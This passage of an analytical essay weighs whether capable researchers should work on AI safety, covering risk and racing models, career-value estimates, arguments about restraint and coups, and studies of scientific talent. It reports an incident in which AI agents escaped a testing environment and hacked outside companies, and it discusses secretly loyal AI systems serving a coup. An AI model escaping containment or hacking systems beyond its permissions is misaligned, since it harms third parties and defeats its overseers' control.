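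Knowledge gained early protects more because it reduces the danger in every later month. The danger over the whole period adds up to about 1.39, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1.39), or 75 per cent. A discovery that halves the danger from then on lowers this probability to 50 per cent if the company has it on the first day. If the discovery comes halfway up the capability scale, when a quarter of the danger has already passed, the probability falls only to 58 per cent.

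Gan then lets the company move computing power from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 per cent of their services over the period. A constant safety share of 14.8 per cent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. If the company instead starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and returns to 5 per cent by the middle of the capability scale, the probability falls to 51 per cent for the same loss of services, and no capability arrives later. If the full-speed probability is 25 per cent, front-loading safety lowers it to 14 per cent.

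Both falls follow from assumed inputs. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that a stricter safety regime would lower the figure to 40 per cent. Gan treats that regime as a twelve-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. On this calculation, a month of ordinary safety work makes everything afterwards about 8 per cent less dangerous.

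The result depends heavily on that one number. Raising productivity by a tenth in the equations, with nothing else changed, lowers the full-speed probability from 75 to about 70 per cent. Halving productivity raises the probability to about 94 per cent. An influx of able researchers would presumably affect this number by learning more from the same computers. If so, talent could matter a great deal in the model, but the size of the effect depends on a forecaster's judgement.

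Whether slowing capability research helps also depends on how productive safety research is. A slower company has more time to learn before it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer operating risky systems. At the productivity Gan assumes, the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure, but below about 16 per cent of that productivity it no longer does. If safety researchers learned nothing at all, moving computing power from capability research to safety would increase the danger.

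### Rivals who spend safety on speed

The company in Gan's model faces a deadline but no rivals that react to what it does. A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman includes such rivals, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets it out in detail. In the model, firms compete to build transformative AI first. Each firm chooses how safely to work, and working more safely slows it down. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

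Suppose two equally matched firms each work safely enough to have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster if they win. Each values winning without a disaster at 1 and any other outcome, including a rival's victory, at 0, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If one firm cuts its safety to 80 per cent and this raises its chance of winning to 70 per cent, its expected payoff rises to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the rival then makes the same cut, the chances of winning are even again, but each firm's expected payoff falls to 0.40 and the risk of disaster has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent.

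The outcome depends on how much the firms mind losing. If a firm valued a rival's safe victory as much as its own, the cut would lower its expected payoff from 0.9 to 0.83 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9), so it would have no reason to cut.

When safety research lowers the safety tax, a firm can become safer at the same speed, or go faster at the same risk. In a simple illustration, risk is proportional to speed divided by safety knowledge, and knowledge doubles. If the firm keeps its speed, a 10 per cent risk falls to 5 per cent. If it goes 41 per cent faster, the risk falls only to about 7 per cent. If it goes twice as fast, the risk stays at 10 per cent, and at any higher speed the risk is greater than it was before the research.

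More recent models cover how firms divide their resources. Jensen and colleagues (2023) model racing developers who split the computing power they buy between safety and performance, and study the effects of computing prices and safety subsidies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) consider an industry with a fixed pool of resources. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. An extra safety researcher then adds less to safety if the firms respond by moving other people and computers to capability work.

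*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether faster safety progress can end a race. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to the maximum speed. Both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits whenever the leader's capability is outside what Carlsmith calls the safety range, meaning that it exceeds what people know how to make safe. Evenly matched firms pause if they are slightly outside this range but race if they are far outside it. In the version where danger rises linearly with distance from the range, the speed of safety progress shifts the point at which firms switch from pausing to racing. But that point never disappears, even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms could possibly develop AI.

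In the two-firm races modelled in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Research that makes AI somewhat safer could therefore remove the fear that would have led them to stop.

### Logarithmic returns and the next recruit

Estimates of a researcher's marginal value usually start from logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of the field lowers the risk by the same amount. Suppose that a field of 100,000 people would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. A field of N people then lowers it by

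reduction = 0.20 × ln N / ln 100,000

The slope of this curve gives the value of one more person:

value of one more person = 0.20 / (N × ln 100,000)

The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5. One more person lowers the risk by about 50 in a million when the field has 350 people, and by about 16 in a million when it has 1,100. Some writers call a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe a "microdoom". If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, preventing one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average, and preventing sixteen saves nearly 130,000.

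The result barely depends on the assumed 100,000 people. If the field needed ten million people to achieve the full 20-point reduction in risk, the recruit who joins the first 1,100 would still lower the risk by 11 in a million. The 20 points matter much more, because cutting them to 2 would cut each recruit's effect tenfold. The model can't apply to someone who thinks the total risk is below 20 per cent, since research can't remove more risk than there is. It also implies that the first 1,100 people have already lowered the risk by 12 points and that the next 98,900 would lower it by only 8 more, so anyone who doubts that the field has achieved so much has reason to doubt the curve.

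Many estimates skip the curve and divide the field's total effect by the number of people in it. One version assumes that 350 people lower the risk by 10 points and credits each with 286 in a million on average. A reader objected to a similar calculation that the first 500 researchers would achieve far more than half of what 1,000 would, so the next recruit must be worth less than the average. The logarithmic model shows by how much:

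average value / value of one more person = ln N

With 1,100 people the logarithm is 7, so dividing by headcount overstates the recruit's contribution sevenfold.

One reply to this objection was that returns need not diminish so steadily. If a solution requires a team of a certain size, most recruits add nothing and one completes the team. If the size needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2,000, each of the first 2,000 recruits has the same chance of completing the team, so the average is the right figure to use. The logarithmic curve is a better fit for a field that works through its best ideas first than for one that is short of large, organised teams.

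Whichever curve is right, a person's contribution also depends on their ability relative to the field's average, the chance that nobody else would have done the work, and the chance that developers use it. Output is so unequal that in the version with 350 people, a median researcher contributes 31 in a million, compared with an average of 286 in a million. The chance of use should be included only if the 20-point figure assumes that developers always use the work. The values below are illustrative and start from 15.8 in a million, the figure for a field of 1,100 people.

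| Recruit | Ability | Not otherwise done | Used by developers | Reduction in risk (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.3 | 30% | 70% | 1 |
| Average, easy to replace | 1 | 10% | 70% | 1 |
| Average, hard to replace | 1 | 50% | 70% | 6 |
| Exceptional | 10 | 80% | 70% | 88 |
| Exceptional, but mostly ignored | 10 | 80% | 10% | 13 |

The exceptional recruit is worth about eighty times as much as the easily replaced one. A factor of ten comes from ability, and the remaining factor of about eight comes from being harder to replace, which is a result of being exceptional. This supports focusing on the most capable researchers. It also shows how much value is lost if they work on methods that nobody adopts.

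Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive can inflate such estimates. Suppose that if it arrives soon, the field will have had 1,000 people and today's recruit will have had no time to attract others. If it arrives late, the field will have had 100,000 people, 100 of them brought in by the recruit's early work. In both cases the recruit enlarges the field by one part in 1,000. But a model that independently draws the size of the field and the number of people the recruit adds will sometimes combine the 100 extra people with the field of 1,000. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average is about one part in 40, twenty-five times too high.

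### A safety career in dollars

In 2026 an undergraduate who was choosing between safety research and entrepreneurship tried to put a dollar figure on the first option, using deliberately sceptical assumptions. The calculation, posted on a forum, went as follows:

1. The probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.75 per cent.
2. Each doubling of all the safety research done so far lowers that probability by 5 per cent of its value.
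3. A graduate has 3.6 working years before AGI arrives and, as a beginner, does the work of 1.7 average years in that time. The whole field's total is about 15,000 years.
4. There is a 30 per cent chance that nobody else would have done the work.
5. About 90 billion people are at stake, most of them in future generations.
6. Good global health charities can save a life for about $4,000. The effective price is $5,400, because AI may soon make the donation redundant or cut short the life that it saves.

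The conclusion was that a career in safety research does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to those charities.

Readers found that the author had wrongly attributed the 0.75 per cent to a forecasting group called Samotsvety, whose estimate in 2022 was 25 per cent, and had cited a forecast of AGI's arrival that didn't exist. The author now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The post also gives a total of $13.6 million for the whole career, but multiplying its listed inputs gives about $9 million.

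Even so, the estimate is worth comparing with the logarithmic model, which looks similar and also recommends a career in safety. The estimate's inputs imply that one career lowers the risk by about 0.018 in a million, some 860 times less than the 16 in a million above. A factor of 32 comes from the much smaller fall in risk with each doubling. Another factor of 8 comes from counting a short career against all the research done so far, and the remaining factor of 3.3 comes from replaceability.

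The sceptical version still reaches millions of dollars because it counts 90 billion people. If it counts only the eight billion alive now, the $5.1 million a year falls to about $450,000, which is more than most graduates could give away, though a successful entrepreneur might manage it. If the risk were 25 per cent rather than 0.75 per cent, the figure would be about thirty times higher, and the entrepreneur would have no chance of matching it. The undergraduate's choice therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe and on whether future generations count, neither of which can be settled by the calculation.

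It also compares safety research with only one alternative. A donor could give to safety organisations rather than to health charities, and estimates for other careers that reduce catastrophic risks would include the same 90 billion people, so that number cancels out for someone choosing between alignment and pandemic prevention.

### Effectiveness, the input nobody has measured

Every one of these models that includes the effectiveness of safety research assumes how effective it is, yet this is the point in dispute between people who think safety progress will largely decide the outcome and people who don't. One way to compare the assumptions is to calculate the percentage by which risk falls in each model when research effort doubles.

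| Model | What doubles | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Spending, from 1 to 2 per cent of GDP for ten years | 3% |
| Logarithmic model, at a risk of 30 per cent | People in the field | 4% |
| Undergraduate's estimate | All research done so far | 5% |
| Gan | Safety's share of computing power, from 5 to 10 per cent | 13% |

The figures are fairly close, but none is based on observation. The logarithmic model's figure follows from a guess about a field of 100,000 people, and the 5 per cent is the lower end of a range a commenter suggested. People who have to guess seem to choose numbers that sound modest, which would explain the agreement.

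The models' estimates also diverge away from the chosen points. At baseline, the first $1 billion in Jones's model lowers the risk by about 0.12 in a million. In the logarithmic model, one additional researcher, who costs a tiny fraction of that, lowers it by more than a hundred times as much. Part of the gap arises because Jones's model starts from a risk of 1 per cent and the logarithmic model from more than 20 per cent. Most of it comes from the shape of the curves. Early spending in Jones's model is hardly more productive than later spending, so it takes trillions of dollars to make much difference, whereas the early researchers in the logarithmic model achieve most of what anyone will. The estimates differ most when the field is small, as the real one still is.

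The undergraduate's estimate also leaves out the chance that safety research does more harm than good. When a commenter pointed this out, the undergraduate suggested putting that chance at 10 per cent. If doubling the field lowers the risk by 10 per cent when the research helps and raises it by 10 per cent when it harms, the expected reduction is then 8 per cent. If help and harm are equally likely, the expected reduction is zero, so the 90 billion people at stake add nothing to the case for the research.

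Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that nobody should take estimates of this kind at face value, because a calculation built from guesses is weak evidence and should be weighed against what similar projects usually achieve. If projects typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take a factor of ten, and a rough calculation gives 1,000 units, give or take a factor of a hundred, then the calculation gets a fifth of the weight on a logarithmic scale. The best guess is the fifth root of 1,000, or about 4 units. If better evidence narrowed the calculation's error to a factor of ten, it would get half the weight and the best guess would rise to about 32. Someone who thinks work on catastrophic risks has little in common with ordinary charity would start from a different figure and make a smaller correction.

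Better evidence would have to show how effective the research is. Gan suggests measuring the rate at which particular safety work reduces the danger that assessors find, rather than counting publications or evaluation tasks. Nobody can observe how often superintelligent systems escape control, so any such measurement will come from weaker systems. A sceptic can accept the measurement and still deny that the same methods would work on stronger systems.

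## Arguments that something other than safety research decides the outcome

Some people think the outcome of advanced AI depends mainly on something other than safety research, such as politics, commercial pressure or the strength of society's defences. They reject different steps of the argument for putting the most capable researchers into safety, so they disagree about what those researchers should work on.

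### Too little time to solve alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent system made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Developers train these systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose what goals a system will end up with. If the first system able to overpower us had the wrong goals, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

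Yudkowsky and Soares think that solving alignment would determine how advanced AI turns out, but they don't think today's most capable researchers could solve it. According to Carlsmith, they believe the problem needs researchers smarter than humanity's current geniuses, so even recruiting every Fields medallist would not be enough. They want the world to stop developing advanced AI, enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced humans.

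The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, has changed its work to match. According to MIRI (2024), it began by trying to hasten smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment. In December 2020, Soares wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, expecting to prioritize policy and communications over research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while politicians and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than it expected. By the end of 2024, it was setting up several new teams.

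MIRI's main aim is an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments won't agree to that yet, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later. It thought these efforts were very unlikely to save us, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research remained the institute's comparative advantage. This person thought that government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies lacked strong technical evidence. A reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

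Enhancing human intelligence would also take a long time. Carlsmith expects most biological routes to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the method, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Copying human brains into computers might produce researchers who think much faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

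Carlsmith replies that abandoning alignment research makes sense only for someone highly confident that nothing but a ban lasting decades can save us. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that only such a ban would work. If advocates raise the probability of the ban from 2 to 3 per cent, they add 0.8 of a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival (leaving aside any benefit of the ban in the other cases). If researchers raise the chance of solving alignment by 5 points in the remaining 20 per cent of cases, they add 1 point. So even someone who thinks alignment research will probably fail may have reason to do it. With slightly different numbers, the same calculation would favour advocacy.

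### Developers who don't use what they know

Even if alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine was, a company might skip the work to beat a rival, or because its chief executive wants the power that comes with being first. Faster safety research would then do little for the outcome, because the company would not apply what researchers had discovered.

A company can also fail even if it uses everything it knows. Steam pumps don't need brakes, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built his 1769 steam-powered vehicle without them. He allegedly drove it into a wall. Later engineers could learn from his crash, but the developers of superintelligent AI might not get a second chance.

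Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. David Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to go public. If Karpf is right that the industry can't restrain itself, the people in shortest supply are legislators, auditors and lawyers who can make companies act on what their researchers tell them.

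Still, regulators can't require a test that nobody has invented, and companies are more likely to adopt methods that cost them little. Researchers may also influence adoption through their choice of employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. After a few recruits do this, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. If this is right, a researcher with several job offers can improve safety even at a company she turns down.

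Amodei gives no figures, though, and his company benefits from the claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also argues that Anthropic's race to stay ahead encourages its rivals to race too.

### Aligned systems that still do harm

Even if developers apply every known safety method, the outcome may be bad because the people an aligned system serves may have bad intentions. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to benefit humanity regardless of how people apply its results. A method that makes AI systems follow orders reliably would help a secret police force as well as a hospital. Critch therefore wants researchers to consider who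 will use their work and for what.

Tom Davidson and colleagues describe an extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, so soldiers or officials can stop them by refusing. A leader with enough obedient AI systems would need far fewer people. The systems might be openly loyal to the leader, or secretly loyal because someone tampered with their training. A small group might also gain exclusive access to systems that are unusually good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. In each case, aligning the systems better with the wrong person would make a coup easier.

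Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without a coup or an AI system turning against them. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. If AI systems do the work, that dependence fades. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, much as some oil-rich states neglect theirs. The changes can reinforce each other, because those who profit from replacing people can spend the money on political influence to remove rules that protect jobs. This could happen even if each step benefited whoever took it and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

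If these arguments are right, safety progress is not enough for a good outcome, and economists, political scientists and people who design institutions also have work to do. Safety researchers can help with some of it. For example, they can use interpretability and evaluations to find secret loyalties, and developers can train systems to refuse to take part in a coup. Slow disempowerment is harder for them to prevent, because competition can push companies to replace people with AI systems even if those systems pass every alignment test. Alignment is still necessary, because people who can't control their AI systems will find it difficult to protect democracy from them. Whether the next able person should work on alignment or on institutions depends on which is further behind, and none of these works measures that.

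### Safety outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by training it well, because whether an action is harmful can depend on the setting. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. An email filter or a bank's payment checks may be better able to stop the fraud, whichever model wrote the message.

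They would therefore put more effort into making society resilient, for instance by improving cybersecurity and giving regulators more technical staff. A gifted programmer might do more good by repairing widely used software than by training one model to refuse requests to attack it, because the repair also protects against every other model and human hackers.

A dangerous system may, however, act before any organisation has adopted it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The slow pace at which hospitals and banks buy software did not prevent this. Amodei grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, which fits the view that society can absorb such shocks. But he fears that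 within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Stronger defences also take time to build. After the incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI development so that society could "harden" against its new capabilities. Altman expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but his statement gives their priorities some support. Carlsmith counts making the world harder to attack as safety progress, so part of the disagreement is over whether to protect the model or its surroundings.

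### Ordinary engineering may be enough

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers have far more influence over an AI system than parents or employers have over a person. Developers can inspect every connection inside the system, choose everything it learns from and directly adjust whatever produces a bad answer. If this is enough to make systems safe, companies will do most of the safety work anyway, because customers want products that behave. One more brilliant safety researcher would then change the outcome little, and she might do more good by using AI to cure diseases. Delaying advanced AI would also do harm, because about 60 million people die each year and it might help to save many of them.

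Amodei holds a more cautious version of this view. He writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small" and that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei gives no reason to think AI can be built safely, or that Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. Mowshowitz is right that the essay gives neither reason. Careful engineering works best when engineers can survive their failures and study them, as they can with the aircraft in Ng's comparison. The disagreement is about whether superintelligent AI would allow that.

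Even confident optimists usually admit some doubt. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent. If such a takeover killed everyone, a 1 per cent chance would mean about 80 million expected deaths. Research that showed alignment to be easy would also be useful to optimists, because it would give companies and governments a reason to stop paying for unnecessary precautions.

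### The case for capability restraint

Capability restraint appeals to many people who otherwise disagree, because it could give researchers time to solve alignment and society time to prepare. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that if humanity will die in some realistic scenarios unless it slows AI development, then anyone who accepts this but opposes slowing down is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He wants governments and companies to at least have a working way to slow development, in case stronger evidence of danger appears.

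A company that is ahead of its rivals can slow down and use the time for safety work. Any company can also drop out of the race and publish safety research, though its rivals will continue without it. Regulators can slow all the companies in a country by requiring each to convince a neutral body that its next step is safe. Carlsmith thinks this could work much as it does for aircraft or nuclear power. He is less hopeful that it would work between rival countries, because no neutral body has authority over them and an inspector might pass one country's secrets to another.

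Many people describe the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith shows that it need not be one. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does and 10 per cent if neither rushes. To complete the example, suppose that you value a safe world led by your country at 1, one led by the rival at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first. Your expected results are then:

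| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A country does better by rushing if its rival rushes and by holding back if its rival holds back, because rushing in the second case would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they expect the others to leave. Because each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, a government that assumes its rival will cheat can bring about the race it fears. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever it expects its rival to do.

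Governments would also have to detect cheating. The most advanced chips come from a few companies and run in large data centres, which inspectors can find, but better algorithms are easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a leading developer's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He therefore thinks a pause of at least a few years is more realistic than one lasting decades.

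He worries most that enforcing restraint could concentrate power. If one country used military superiority to stop everyone else from building advanced AI, or if the world merged its AI projects into one, whoever was in charge could abuse that position. Restraint could also cause democratic countries to lose their lead over authoritarian ones. Some forms of restraint might therefore reduce the danger from misaligned AI while increasing the danger of a coup.

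### The letter and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies called for such brakes in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary, and did not ask for an immediate halt (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By the next day, the letter had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

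Amodei went further in September and argued for slowing down now. He gives two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI has been advancing much faster because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic has committed to doing whatever its rivals do.
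2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Under this plan, companies would keep training models but spend more time making each one safe. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports the slowdown only if it does not let China overtake the United States and its allies. In his second essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

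The political response has been less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Even the first step has proved difficult. Mowshowitz writes that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

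### Whether restraint competes with safety research

Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to seriously deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks models are now extremely useful for such research. He believes an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment.

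Carlsmith's comparison of the harms and benefits of delay shows why people would have to use the extra time to reduce the risk from AI. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 per cent. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, each year of delay has to lower the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points to benefit people alive today, or by more than 0.1 points to improve humanity's chance of surviving. A delay in which nobody makes AI safer or learns anything useful does neither, even if the risk from AI is 99 per cent.

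Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and research halves it every year. The first four years of delay lower it by 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, and a fifth would lower it by only about 0.6. For people alive today, the best delay is therefore four years, which leaves a risk of 1.25 per cent. If research takes two years to halve the risk, the best delay is six years, which leaves a risk of 2.5 per cent. Faster research therefore shortens the best delay and lowers the remaining risk. It can also make a delay worthwhile when slower research would not.

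However, restraint can hinder this research. A ban on all AI development would also stop experiments on advanced systems, and Carlsmith thinks any good scheme must allow these experiments, including safety research done by AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are less troubled by losing these experiments because they expect little from them. People therefore disagree about how strict a pause should be partly because they disagree about whether alignment researchers can succeed.

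Research can also strengthen or weaken the case for restraint. In the stag hunt, a government that wrongly estimated the risk of rushing at 10 per cent would expect 0.9 from rushing alone, more than the 0.675 from holding back with its rival. Convincing evidence that the risk was 50 per cent would change its choice. But if a new safety method lowered the true risk of rushing to 30 per cent and changed nothing else, rushing alone would be worth 0.7, which is also more than 0.675. A government might then abandon restraint, even though holding back would leave a risk of only 10 per cent.

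A government also can't enforce a speed limit on AI development without a way to measure speed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers "pacing" to "pause". Measuring dangerous capabilities, checking how rivals use their chips and checking a company's safety claims without exposing its secrets are technical problems. The most capable researchers could work on them without leaving safety research.

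Negotiating a treaty or passing a law takes different skills from research, and a researcher who moves from a laboratory to a ministry gives up most of her experiments. Signing a letter takes far less time away from research. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* by 2 August, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist. Politicians take them seriously largely because of the research they have done.

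## Studies of scientists: unequal ability and the cost of changing field

The illustrative table of recruits was based on the assumptions that an exceptional researcher produces ten times as much as an average one, and that she would be as exceptional in AI safety as in her previous field. Economists have studied both assumptions in mathematics and the life sciences, using records of thousands of careers. None of them studied AI safety, so their findings support or weaken the talent link only to the extent that safety research resembles those fields.

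### How unequal scientists are

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. If nobody in a field writes more than a hundred papers, this rule implies that 61 per cent of authors write just one, and that the 6 per cent who write ten or more produce about 45 per cent of all papers. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) notes that funding and citations are also extremely skewed.

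Scientists of equal ability can differ in output, because early success brings money, students and better colleagues, all of which lead to more papers. A fairer test needs a measure of ability from before the career began. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) uses scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which teenagers solve six problems for up to 42 points. It covers all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, and compares contestants from the same country and year. Each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. If these rates compound, ten extra points correspond to about 29 per cent more publications and 52 per cent more citations.

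The differences are largest for exceptional achievements. A gold medallist was about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. Only about nine contestants (0.2 per cent) ever won one, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But the contest medallists were also cited more than other mathematicians and were more likely to be invited to speak at the field's main congress. Scores on the hardest problems predicted later success better than scores on the easy ones.

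The study can't separate innate ability from practice, and Agarwal and Gaule don't claim that it does, but the distinction may not matter much to someone recruiting researchers. A bigger concern is that olympiad contestants work alone for a few hours on problems with known solutions, while research problems may have no solution. The scores still predict research success, which suggests that ability shown under quick feedback carries over to slower work, at least within the same subject.

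However, contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate. Some may have cared less about mathematics or found valuable work elsewhere, but others probably lacked money or a good university nearby. A field short of talent might recruit some of these people for less than a famous professor would cost.

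### What a star adds to a field

A gifted researcher may also make her colleagues more productive. This is hard to measure because gifted researchers attract good colleagues, so Azoulay and colleagues followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly while still active. They matched nearly all of these 5,267 coauthors, who worked at American medical schools, with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had lived. After an eminent scientist's death, the coauthors' output, weighted by how often the journals they published in are cited, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

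Stars had 47 coauthors on average, so the total loss was equivalent to the work of two to four coauthors, in addition to the star's own. Coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas rather than favours, because those who worked on topics close to the star's suffered more, while those whose star had recently sat on a grant panel suffered no more than the rest. An exceptional recruit to AI safety may likewise contribute more than her own papers, provided her colleagues work on closely related questions.

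A star scientist's death may still benefit the field, even if it hurts the star's coauthors. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), compared 3,076 narrow subfields that had lost one of 452 stars with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive. After a star died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the estimated overall effect was a rise of 5.2 per cent, though the margin of error includes no change.

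Most of the growth came from outsiders who had previously published little or nothing in the subfield, though they were not necessarily beginners. They worked on its central topics but drew on different and more recent literature. The increase was greatest among the most highly cited papers. Few of the stars could have kept outsiders out directly, since only three of the 452 sat on federal grant review panels in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. Outsiders entered mainly the subfields that had lost an especially eminent star, and Azoulay and colleagues infer from this that they had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

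This finding makes it easier to justify moving a star into AI safety, because her old field loses less than her reputation suggests if outsiders would make up for her departure. Unlike a scientist who dies, one who changes field can still help her former coauthors, and she may also still intimidate outsiders. But the same finding suggests that a few celebrated recruits could discourage people with different ideas from working on AI safety, and nobody yet knows which ideas alignment will need.

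### What it costs to change field

Ryan Hill and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), compared millions of papers and patents with their authors' previous work. For papers, they measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the mix of journals each paper cited with the mix its authors had cited before. About 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field, compared with about 2 per cent of those furthest away. This penalty for changing direction has grown over the past five decades and affects researchers at every career stage.

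The response to covid was close to what advocates of AI safety have in mind, because it drew scientists from many fields to one urgent problem. Papers on covid attracted unusual attention, but despite the urgency, those by scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse than those by scientists who had stayed closer to it.

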